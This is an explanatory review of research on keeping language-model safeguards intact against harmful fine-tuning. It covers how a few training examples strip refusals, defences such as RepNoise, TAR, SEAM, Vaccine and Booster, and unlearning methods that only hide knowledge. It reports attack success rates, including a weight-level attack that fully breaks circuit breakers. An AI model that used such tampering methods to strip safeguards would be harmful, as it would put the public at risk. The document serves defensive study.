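# Should AI Safety Live in a Model's Weights or in Its Training Procedure?

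## What is the difference between safety in the weights and safety in the training procedure?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models. Further training can weaken these safeguards, whether or not the person doing it intends to. Researchers have developed two kinds of defence. One alters the finished model so that later attempts to train it for harmful uses fail or progress slowly. The other constrains the training itself, for instance by penalising drift from a safe version of the model or by filtering the text from which the model first learns.

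### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them. The weights determine the model's behaviour by setting how probable each possible next word is after any given text. Most of the experiments below use models with one to eight billion weights.

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs billions of words of text through the model. At each word, the training software compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. The resulting model writes fluently and has learned a great deal, including harmful material, but it does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers therefore train it again on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between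 rival answers. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse. It makes the same kind of small adjustments to the same weights, so the model has no separate safety component that later training would leave unchanged.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past exchanges with its customers. Let θ stand for the finished weights, and let each example pair a prompt x with a wanted answer y. Fine-tuning then looks for the change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

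−Σ log p(y | x; θ + Δ)

Here p is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, assigns to the wanted answer. The sum has no term for safety, so it does not penalize a change that fits the examples but also weakens refusals.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the parameters (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*).

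Some companies sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer sends in examples and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that the developer cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

### What fine-tuning does to refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) prompted most of this research. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, drawn from the uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies with the worst grade.

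Before fine-tuning, the harmfulness rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.3% for Llama. After training on ten harmful examples, they were 88.8% and 50.0%. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20, and the Llama run took five updates to the weights. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to put the safeguards in. Screening the training data for harmful text would not have been enough, because ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the models to put obedience first, raised the rates to as high as 87.3% and 72.1%.

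More surprisingly, training on ordinary data also made the models less safe. Alpaca is a public collection of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. One pass of training on it raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. (GPT-3.5 Turbo starts from a higher rate here than in the test above because it ran under different standing instructions.) Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

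Both models are old now, but the finding has held up on newer ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. At least one attack succeeded against every model while preserving most of its general ability. Early runs on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results. Closed models are vulnerable too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes successful attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through hosted fine-tuning.

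Studies have continued to find that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make models less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports weaker refusals after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, though the drop was smaller than after harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the starkest results. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the share of unsafe replies rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. More safety training beforehand did not prevent this. In a version of the Llama model trained on 256 extra safety examples, the share rose from 0% to 85.7%.

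Guo and colleagues also examined what the fine-tuning had broken. They copied the final layer's activations (the intermediate results of the model's calculation) from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's lean towards refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe replies back to zero. So the fine-tuning had cut the link from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, without erasing whatever the model uses to recognize one. That makes the damage easier to repair, but it is a problem for anyone relying on refusals to contain dangerous knowledge, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in place.

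Researchers still disagree about how much of the accidental damage is avoidable. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame much of it on poor training settings. They cut unsafe replies after harmless fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by adjusting the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the number of examples used for each change. One harmless dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage. Poor settings may also have inflated the 75% figure. Guo and colleagues used the highest learning rate that Kim and colleagues had tried on Llama-2, and their Llama model also lost almost 14 points on a test of general knowledge, which is a sign that the training was too aggressive. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left only 2.4% of replies unsafe, although 5,000 examples raised that to 44.8%. However, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings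 for Llama on Alpaca and still got their 16.1% result.

Some of the reported loss of safety from fine-tuning on harmless data is probably a measurement artefact. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four small models on five harmless datasets. The two largest ended up about as safe as they had started, and one model became safer. Some of the models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions and now replied to everything with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. These findings don't change the result for harmful data.

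### Two families, three moments

The sum above has a starting point, θ, a set of examples, and a rule for scoring them. A defence in the weights changes θ before anyone fine-tunes, and leaves the later user's examples and scoring alone. A defence in the training procedure changes the examples or the scoring. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes the common form of this second defence, in which the person running the training adds a safety loss to the fine-tuning loss, with some weighting between them, and minimizes both together.

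The distinction between safety in the weights and safety in the training procedure combines how a defence works with when it acts. Defences are hard to sort by how they work, because developers edit finished weights by training them further, and a training constraint affects the model only through the resulting weights. It is more useful to sort them by when they act, because the timing determines who has to act and what a later user receives.

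| Moment | Who acts | Defences that act here | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | The developer | Pretraining data filtering; safety training | It stays in the released weights until later training undoes it |
| Edit of finished weights before release | The developer | Immunization; unlearning | It stays in the released weights until later training undoes it |
| Later fine-tuning run | A host, or a downstream user who holds the weights | KL anchor; added safe examples | The constraint acts only in runs that include it |

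Immunization alters a model's weights before release so that later training towards a harmful task fails or is slow. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. Both clearly belong to the weights family. Pretraining data filtering, which removes text on a chosen subject before a model is first trained, is harder to classify. It is clearly a constraint on training, since it changes only the training examples. But its whole effect ends up in θ, so a person who downloads the model years later gets that effect without doing anything, just as they would with an edit to the weights.

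A KL anchor is a training penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a trusted reference model. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) Filtering and the KL anchor are both training-procedure defences, but they have little else in common. The anchor applies only during the training run that includes it. The resulting weights may well be safer than they would otherwise have been, but the penalty won't apply when someone else fine-tunes them unless that person adds it again.

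The categories in the table overlap slightly. Some immunization methods change the safety training itself, so Hossain and colleagues group everything a developer does to harden a model before release as "alignment-stage defences". Both they and Li and colleagues also recognize repair after a fine-tuning run. In practice, whoever controls the model at that point does the repair, so it adds a step to the table's last row but not a new actor.

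### Accidental damage and deliberate tampering

Harmful fine-tuning covers two situations that call for different defences. Hossain and colleagues call it accidental tampering when a developer adapts a model for a benign purpose and erodes its safeguards as a side effect. In malicious tampering, the harmful behaviour is the aim. Such tampering is fairly common. The Centre for Future Generations reports in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face carries thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose guardrails someone has deliberately removed.

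Malicious attacks also do more damage than harmless fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning in *TamperBench* and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The 0.35 is high for accidental damage, because *TamperBench* searched over settings and kept the ones that did the most harm, which an ordinary user would not do.

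For a defender, the cases differ in whether the person fine-tuning the model will cooperate. A company that wants a polite customer-service bot has every reason to use a KL anchor, gentler settings or a few hundred safety examples, if told to do so. An attacker who has the weights will use none of these. Hosted fine-tuning lies in between because the attacker chooses the examples but little else. In OpenAI's service in 2023, customers could change only one setting, the number of passes over the data. A defence that works well against accidents may therefore fail completely against an attacker with a downloaded copy, and a test on harmless data cannot reveal this. For this reason, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) requires immunization to hold when the attacker picks the training settings, within some budget.

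### Three demands on a defence

A defence against harmful fine-tuning has to keep the model useful, since ruining a model would also prevent anyone from fine-tuning it for harm. Rosati and colleagues (2024) set out conditions for such a defence in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. Their conditions can be summarized as three demands, which also suit defences other than immunization.

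The defence must resist harmful training. Let φ be the most harmfulness the defender will accept, on some agreed measure. Resistance is strong if harmful training never takes the model past φ, however long it runs. It is weak if training can take the model past φ, but only after more steps than the attacker's budget allows, so any claim of weak resistance must state a number of steps. Resistance also has to include generalization, which Rosati and colleagues list as a separate condition. The defender will not have seen the attacker's examples, so the defence must hold against harmful data that was not used to build it.

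The model must also stay useful, which they call stability. On harmless tasks, the defended model should perform about as well as the undefended one. Usefulness also matters when evaluating attacks. When Hossain and colleagues picked out each model's worst result, they counted only attacks that lowered its score on a general test by no more than a tenth, because a model that agrees to every request but can't carry any of them out is not much of a threat.

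Finally, harmless fine-tuning must remain possible, with the defended model learning a new harmless task in about as many steps as the undefended one. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) makes this part of the goal of immunization. Rosati and colleagues call it optional, because a model nobody can retrain is still protected, but they warn that if a defence blocks ordinary fine-tuning, people with no bad intentions will put effort into removing it. A KL anchor can fail this requirement too, because a penalty heavy enough to hold every answer close to the reference model will also stop the customer's model from learning its intended task.

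## How can weights be altered to resist later fine-tuning?

A developer who releases a model's weights controls only the starting point, θ, of any later training by others. Immunization therefore means finding weights that work well as released but from which harmful training goes badly. The attacker may find little to build on, make no progress for hundreds of steps, or end up with a broken model.

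### Counting the attacker's steps

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* puts the demands on such a defence into formulas built around the attacker's training budget. Write f(t) for the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training and φ, as before, for the most that the defender will accept. Strong resistance then means

f(t) ≤ φ for every t

For weak resistance, let t* be the first step at which f(t) exceeds φ. The defender makes t* as large as possible, and the defence succeeds against any attacker who can run fewer than t* steps.

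The framework assumes that the attacker cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, since otherwise they would not need anyone else's weights. A defence that can eventually be broken is therefore still useful if breaking it costs about as much as building a model without safeguards. Undefended models fall far short of this. The Llama-2 chat model in Qi and colleagues' experiment lost much of its safety in five fine-tuning steps. The number of steps means little on its own because the learning rate affects the size of each step, so the framework paper recommends testing a defence at learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it.

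The model must also stay useful (stability), remain trainable on harmless tasks, and resist harmful examples that the defender did not use (generalization). The paper distinguishes two degrees of generalization. In the in-domain case, the defender and the attacker use the same kind of examples, such as toxic comments. In the cross-domain case, the defender might use toxic comments while the attacker trains on answers to harmful questions.

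The paper's stricter suggestion is to set φ at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A laxer limit only requires the defended model to be less harmful after the attack than an undefended model would be, and the paper does not count meeting that limit as an actual defence. Several of the results below meet only the laxer limit.

### Representation noising

A language model works in layers. Each layer turns the activations it receives from the layer beneath into new ones, and the last layer's activations fix the probabilities of the next word. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the activations for harmful text largely intact and only steers the output away from them. Fine-tuning can then restore the harmful behaviour quickly, because it has so little to rebuild. Their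 method, RepNoise, scrambles those activations before release. Its training loss is

L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is the usual next-word loss on harmless examples, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. ℓ_ascent is the same loss on harmful answers, but it has a minus sign, so training raises it and makes those answers less probable. ℓ_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). The constants α and β set how much the noise and ascent terms count.

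The ascent term alone would make the model bad at writing harmful text, so it is fair to ask what the noise adds. The argument comes from information theory. Let X be a harmful text, Z the activations it produces and Y the model's output. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the output depends on the text only by way of the activations,

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

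Raising ℓ_ascent can lower the left side of the inequality while leaving the right side high. The model then no longer writes the harmful text, but its activations still hold the information it would need to do so. If the activations are pure noise, I(X;Z) is zero, so they contain no information about X that later layers or an attacker's training could use.

RepNoise applies the noise in every layer, to the output of a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The model adds this output to a running total passed up from the layers below. Rosati and colleagues applied the noise before this addition because afterwards neighbouring layers look much alike and whatever is specific to one layer gets lost. They also paired each harmful answer with a refusal of the same question and skipped the words the two had in common, so that the method would not scramble the question itself.

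Experiments with RepNoise suggest that its protection depends on how deep the changes to the weights go. With only the stability and ascent terms, the weights changed mostly in the last layers, and the strongest attack in the main comparison raised harmfulness to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the noise term spread the changes through the whole model, and the same attack reached only 0.12. Freezing the lowest third of the layers while applying RepNoise removed all the protection, whereas freezing the top third made almost no difference. A simple classifier trained to tell from the activations whether a text was harmful did worse on the noised model than on the original, and a harmful fine-tuning run did not restore its accuracy.

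The main results are for Llama-2-7b-chat. Training on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset, raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. The noised model ended at 0.12 or 0.13, much lower but still above the 0.05 that the stricter φ would require. Noising lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only from 46% to 45%, and the noised model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did.

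These figures describe a best case, in which the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. Withholding whole categories of harm from the defence made little difference, but those categories still came from BeaverTails. When the attacker used 100 questions from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions compiled by Qi and colleagues, harmfulness reached 0.74. Noising with questions and answers gave little or no protection against training on toxic text, and under the weakest such attack the noised model scored worse than the undefended one (0.63 against 0.40). So RepNoise generalizes only within a domain. Higher learning rates also defeated it. Its success varied so much with the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run, that the researchers did not average their main results over seeds.

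Noising also did not help with accidental damage. After fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions, the noised model's answers scored 2.13 on a five-point harmfulness scale, compared with 1.68 for the original model.

RepNoise needs a modest amount of compute in absolute terms. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a rival method, reports that RepNoise took 2.7 hours, compared with about half an hour for ordinary safety training, and used roughly 50% more memory. The paired data may be the bigger burden, since every harmful question needs both a harmful answer and a safe one.

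### TAR: rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method built around simulated fine-tuning, which RepNoise does not use.

The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used one that maps the activations for hazardous text to random vectors, which fine-tuning undoes easily if nothing follows it. Then comes a loop within a loop. In the inner loop, the software fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well that attack went, returns to the weights from before the attack, and changes them so that the same attack would go worse. A new simulated attack then starts from the changed weights. The outer loop minimizes

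λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack and E for the average over the kinds of attack in the rehearsal. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attack has failed. L_retain protects ordinary ability: it adds the next-word loss on harmless text to a penalty for shifting the model's activations on that text. The two λs set the balance between resistance and ability.

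For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_TR that rewards entropy, which is highest when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next words. With that loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the 64 steps. The more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with the sign flipped, did not work well. When the resulting weights were attacked, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then came back down.

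Calculating the outer update exactly would mean tracing the effect of each starting weight through all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model with eight billion weights, so TAR approximates it. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack had shifted them by a fixed amount. Even with this approximation, training took eight large A100 graphics processors, and the 750 rounds used for dangerous knowledge included 48,000 steps of simulated attack.

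The main tests used multiple-choice questions, including WMDP-Bio, a test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. Afterwards, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with four other knowledge-removal methods were all back above 61%. TAR held up fairly well against attacks almost eight times as long as those rehearsed during its training. Rehearsing longer attacks gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance to some extent by using more compute.

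Protection became unreliable somewhere between 500 and 1,000 steps. In the longer attacks, the result depended on the order of the training examples. The first version of the paper missed this because a software bug limited the tests to orderings already used in TAR's training. Some LoRA-style attacks were also more effective than the average suggests.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary safety-trained model.

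The damage to ordinary ability is the bigger objection. Across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions, accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions fell by 10.6 points on average. In the biology version it fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the stability condition. The models remained trainable, at least in one test. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and left its WMDP-Bio score near chance.

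When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly on everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues are not concerned when this happens to an attacker, but they warn that an honest user whose fine-tuning data happens to contain some text on the protected subject would also end up with a poor model.

### SEAM: making the attacked model fall apart

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method designed to cause this kind of collapse. It links harmful and harmless training so that progress on one damages the other.

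Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's training step of size η changes the weights by −η·g_a. To a first approximation, this changes the harmless loss by

−η · (g_a · g_b)

When the product g_a · g_b is negative, the two gradients point in opposing directions, and every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimize L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b), the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

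The full loss is

L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

with α and β again setting the balance. L_ul is the harmful loss with its sign reversed, much like the ascent term in RepNoise. It moves the starting point further from harmful behaviour, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage on the way. L_up is the loss on refusals of the same harmful questions. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general performance fell to near guessing before any attack. When they left out L_sd, attacks no longer damaged general ability, which confirms that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

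Minimizing L_sd is mathematically difficult because it requires the gradient of a gradient. This involves the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. SEAM avoids the table by shifting the weights very slightly, recalculating the gradients and using the difference. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to the shift, although in practice too small a shift causes rounding problems. The L_sd term still roughly triples the training time.

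Before any attack, the SEAM-protected Llama-2-7B averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and it learned new harmless tasks about equally well. The researchers then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples from categories the defence had not covered. The most aggressive attack left the undefended model with a harmfulness score of 77.5% and its general ability nearly intact. The same attack left the SEAM model with a harmfulness score of zero, but only because it stopped producing informative answers to anything. Its general score fell to 26.6%.

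Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%. No attack in their main series succeeded, but the mildest attack with unseen categories narrowly did, with 11.7% harmfulness and a general score of 49.7%. The defence works by making the model collapse when attacked, so it is weakest against attacks too mild to trigger the collapse.

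Customers who upload a few bad examples by mistake seem unlikely to trigger the trap. When one in five training examples was harmful and the rest were ordinary, the SEAM model kept its general ability and had a harmfulness score of 9.5%, against 76.6% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues also tried some attacks designed with the defence in mind, and SEAM withstood them. They leave open how it would fare against someone who trains the model for a specific harmful task while trying to preserve its abilities, as a determined attacker would want to do. They tested no model with more than eight billion weights.

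### Vaccine and Booster: toughening safety training

RepNoise, TAR and SEAM are meant to withstand an attacker who has the weights. Vaccine and Booster, from a group at Georgia Tech, were designed for hosted fine-tuning, where a customer may upload data with some harmful examples mixed in. Both change the provider's safety training, which is done once for all customers.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the model's activations on its old safety examples. The more harmful data they mixed in, the larger the shift. Vaccine prepares the model by training it under the worst shift of a limited size:

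min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ, δ) ]

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful questions, δ is a disturbance added to the activations in every layer, and ρ is the maximum size of δ. Each training step makes two passes through the model. The first finds the δ that most increases L, and the second adjusts the weights so that the model answers safely despite it.

In a comparison that varied the proportion of harmful fine-tuning data, Vaccine helped most when 5% of the data was harmful, reducing the share of harmful answers from 52.6% with ordinary safety training to 42.8%. With 20% harmful data, the reduction was only 3.4 points. Accuracy on the customer's own task fell by up to 1.8 points. With a different customer task, Vaccine reduced the share of harmful answers by 13.8 points, but 54% of answers were still harmful. Training took twice as long. Huang and colleagues measured almost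 no extra memory use, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes the extra memory needed to disturb every layer as significant and disturbs only selected layers instead.

Booster works on the weights rather than the activations, and it uses harmful answers as well as safe ones. Its loss is

f(θ) + λ · [ h(θ) − h(θ − s·∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖) ]

where f is the loss on safe answers, h the loss on harmful answers, ∇h the gradient of h, and s the length of one simulated training step. The bracket measures how much an attacker would gain from that step. Keeping it small gives a model that learns slowly from harmful examples, even if its harmful loss is not especially high to begin with. In effect, Booster is a one-step relative of TAR.

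Huang and colleagues tested Booster on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 customer examples, a tenth of them harmful. With Booster, 8.3% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 33.7% after ordinary safety training and 28.3% with Vaccine, and accuracy on the customer's task did not fall. But with 2,500 examples, again a tenth of them harmful, the share of harmful answers with Booster rose to 50.9%. Booster's safety training took a little over three times as long as usual. Booster was also sensitive to its settings, and raising λ to twenty times its normal value increased the share of harmful answers to 77%.

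Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *Antibody* that Booster's update is a special case of searching for a flat region of the harmful loss, where no small change to the weights lowers that loss by much. Gradients from harmful examples are small there, so those examples have little effect at the start of fine-tuning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* also argues for flat regions, because large harmful gradients near the released weights let an attacker progress quickly. This fits poorly with the formal argument for RepNoise, in which large gradients count as an obstacle on the attacker's path. RepNoise's proof also drops several terms from the theory it borrows, so the experiments support the method better than the proof does. Whether any such geometry, including work on condition numbers, can guarantee resistance is a separate question.

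### Choosing the attack in advance

All five methods depend on a guess about what the attacker will do. RepNoise, SEAM and Booster need a collection of harmful questions and answers. TAR needs hazardous text and a set of attacks to simulate. Vaccine needs no harmful answers, but the developer must choose the size of the disturbance, ρ, without knowing how large a disturbance the attack will cause.

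The guess can require surprisingly little data. Fifty harmful examples were enough for Booster in one test, although twenty were not. But a wrong guess can leave a model poorly protected, and the methods' results in tests by rival researchers suggest how much the choice matters. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, Vaccine gave almost no protection against the stronger attacks. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, RepNoise barely improved on ordinary safety training, with 32.1% of answers harmful compared with 33.7%. Both results come from researchers with competing methods, so tests by outsiders are better evidence.

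A defence can work very well against an attack that the developer has prepared it for. After Rosati and colleagues added 230 questions from HEx-PHI to the RepNoise defence, an attack using the other 100 reached a harmfulness of only 0.01, down from 0.74. One type of attack broke early versions of TAR, bringing the WMDP-Bio score back to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the rehearsal, the score after such attacks was 29.7%. The provider of a hosted model can keep making such repairs, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make them before release, because people who have already downloaded the weights can keep the unrepaired version.

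## Does unlearning remove a capability or hide it?

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it. If a released model contained none of that knowledge, an attacker would have to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a successful jailbreak can still get an informed answer. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), which introduced WMDP-Bio, argues that unlearned models are safer because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. An unlearned model should fail questions on the chosen subject from the day of its release, while immunization only has to withstand later training. TAR combines unlearning and immunization when it is used on dangerous knowledge.

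### Three kinds of method

To make a model unlearn something, a developer starts with a forget set, which contains the unwanted text, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should still know. Ideally, the unlearned model would behave like one trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve that but usually costs too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights.

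Gradient difference raises the next-word loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + α·L_retain

This is roughly RepNoise without the noise. The first term has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing at full strength on text that the model can no longer predict. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that with this term alone a model soon writes gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its original self. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

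(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. Compared with plain gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push from each example by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and falls towards zero as the model forgets the example. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors that researchers first fine-tune into a model. With NPO they could make a model forget half of the set or more and remain usable, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

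Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead. If h is the activation in a chosen layer and h₀ its value in the original model, RMU minimizes

‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α·‖h − h₀‖² on retain text

where u is a fixed random direction and c a constant that sets how far to push. Layers further up then receive a meaningless signal whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject. Li and colleagues also describe a variant, CUT, that steers activations towards those of a novice in the subject. It cut the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and the MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. But the model also lost much of its introductory virology and computer security.

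Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, doesn't need a random target. Its loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(h, h₀))

which reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. A second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were. For models that already refuse, the researchers trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, because otherwise the model would refuse before any harmful activations appeared.

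Circuit breaking is meant to interrupt harmful answers, whether or not the knowledge behind them survives. It cut the average share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of them attacks. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for an attack that changes the numbers encoding a prompt. Zou and colleagues had measured 9.6% for an attack of this kind. Someone with the model's weights can carry out this attack, but someone who can only send the model text can't.

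### What removal and hiding predict

A model that scores at chance after unlearning may have lost the information, or it may still hold the information without using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with mutual information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

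I(U(θ); Y) = 0

so that nobody could work out the answer from the weights, whatever they did with them.

Researchers test whether knowledge is gone or only hidden by retraining the model. Relearning should take about as much training as learning the first time if the knowledge is gone, and less if it is hidden. If it is hidden, training on some of the forgotten facts, or even on unrelated text, should also bring back facts that the training text doesn't contain. The return of those facts is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because retraining a model on the missing facts themselves may just teach them again.

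### Wrappers

To judge whether relearning is fast, researchers need to compare it with learning in a model that never had the ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write simple stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and then trained them to use twists again. Their control was a model that had never seen a story with a twist.

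One of the fine-tuned models and the control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model was at 56% and the control at 31%. After 300 steps they were at 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. These numbers are noisy (another model went from 88% to 50% between steps 30 and 300), but every fine-tuned model was ahead of the control at step 30. In even simpler models trained to count letters, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored a skill that fine-tuning seemed to have erased. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly leaves old abilities alone and adds a thin "wrapper" over them.

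This is an old study of tiny models, and it used ordinary fine-tuning rather than methods designed for unlearning. But those methods seem to have the same weakness. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that models treated with standard unlearning methods quickly relearn what they were trained to forget. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of two such methods, RMU and NPO, lasted only a few dozen training steps at common learning rates.

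### Held-out facts

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment so that retraining could not teach the model the answers it was tested on. They collected facts where knowing some barely helps in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them from Llama-3-8B. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. If the model got those right again, the information must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

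Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and their main results cover only runs that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Guessing would give a rate of about 40% if the original model answered 60% of four-option questions correctly, so most of the knowledge had survived. Retraining recovered most of the held-out facts even after RMU so strong that it reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

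They also checked the test on knowledge they had hidden themselves. They trained the lower half of a model's layers on the birthdays of invented people, then trained the upper half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

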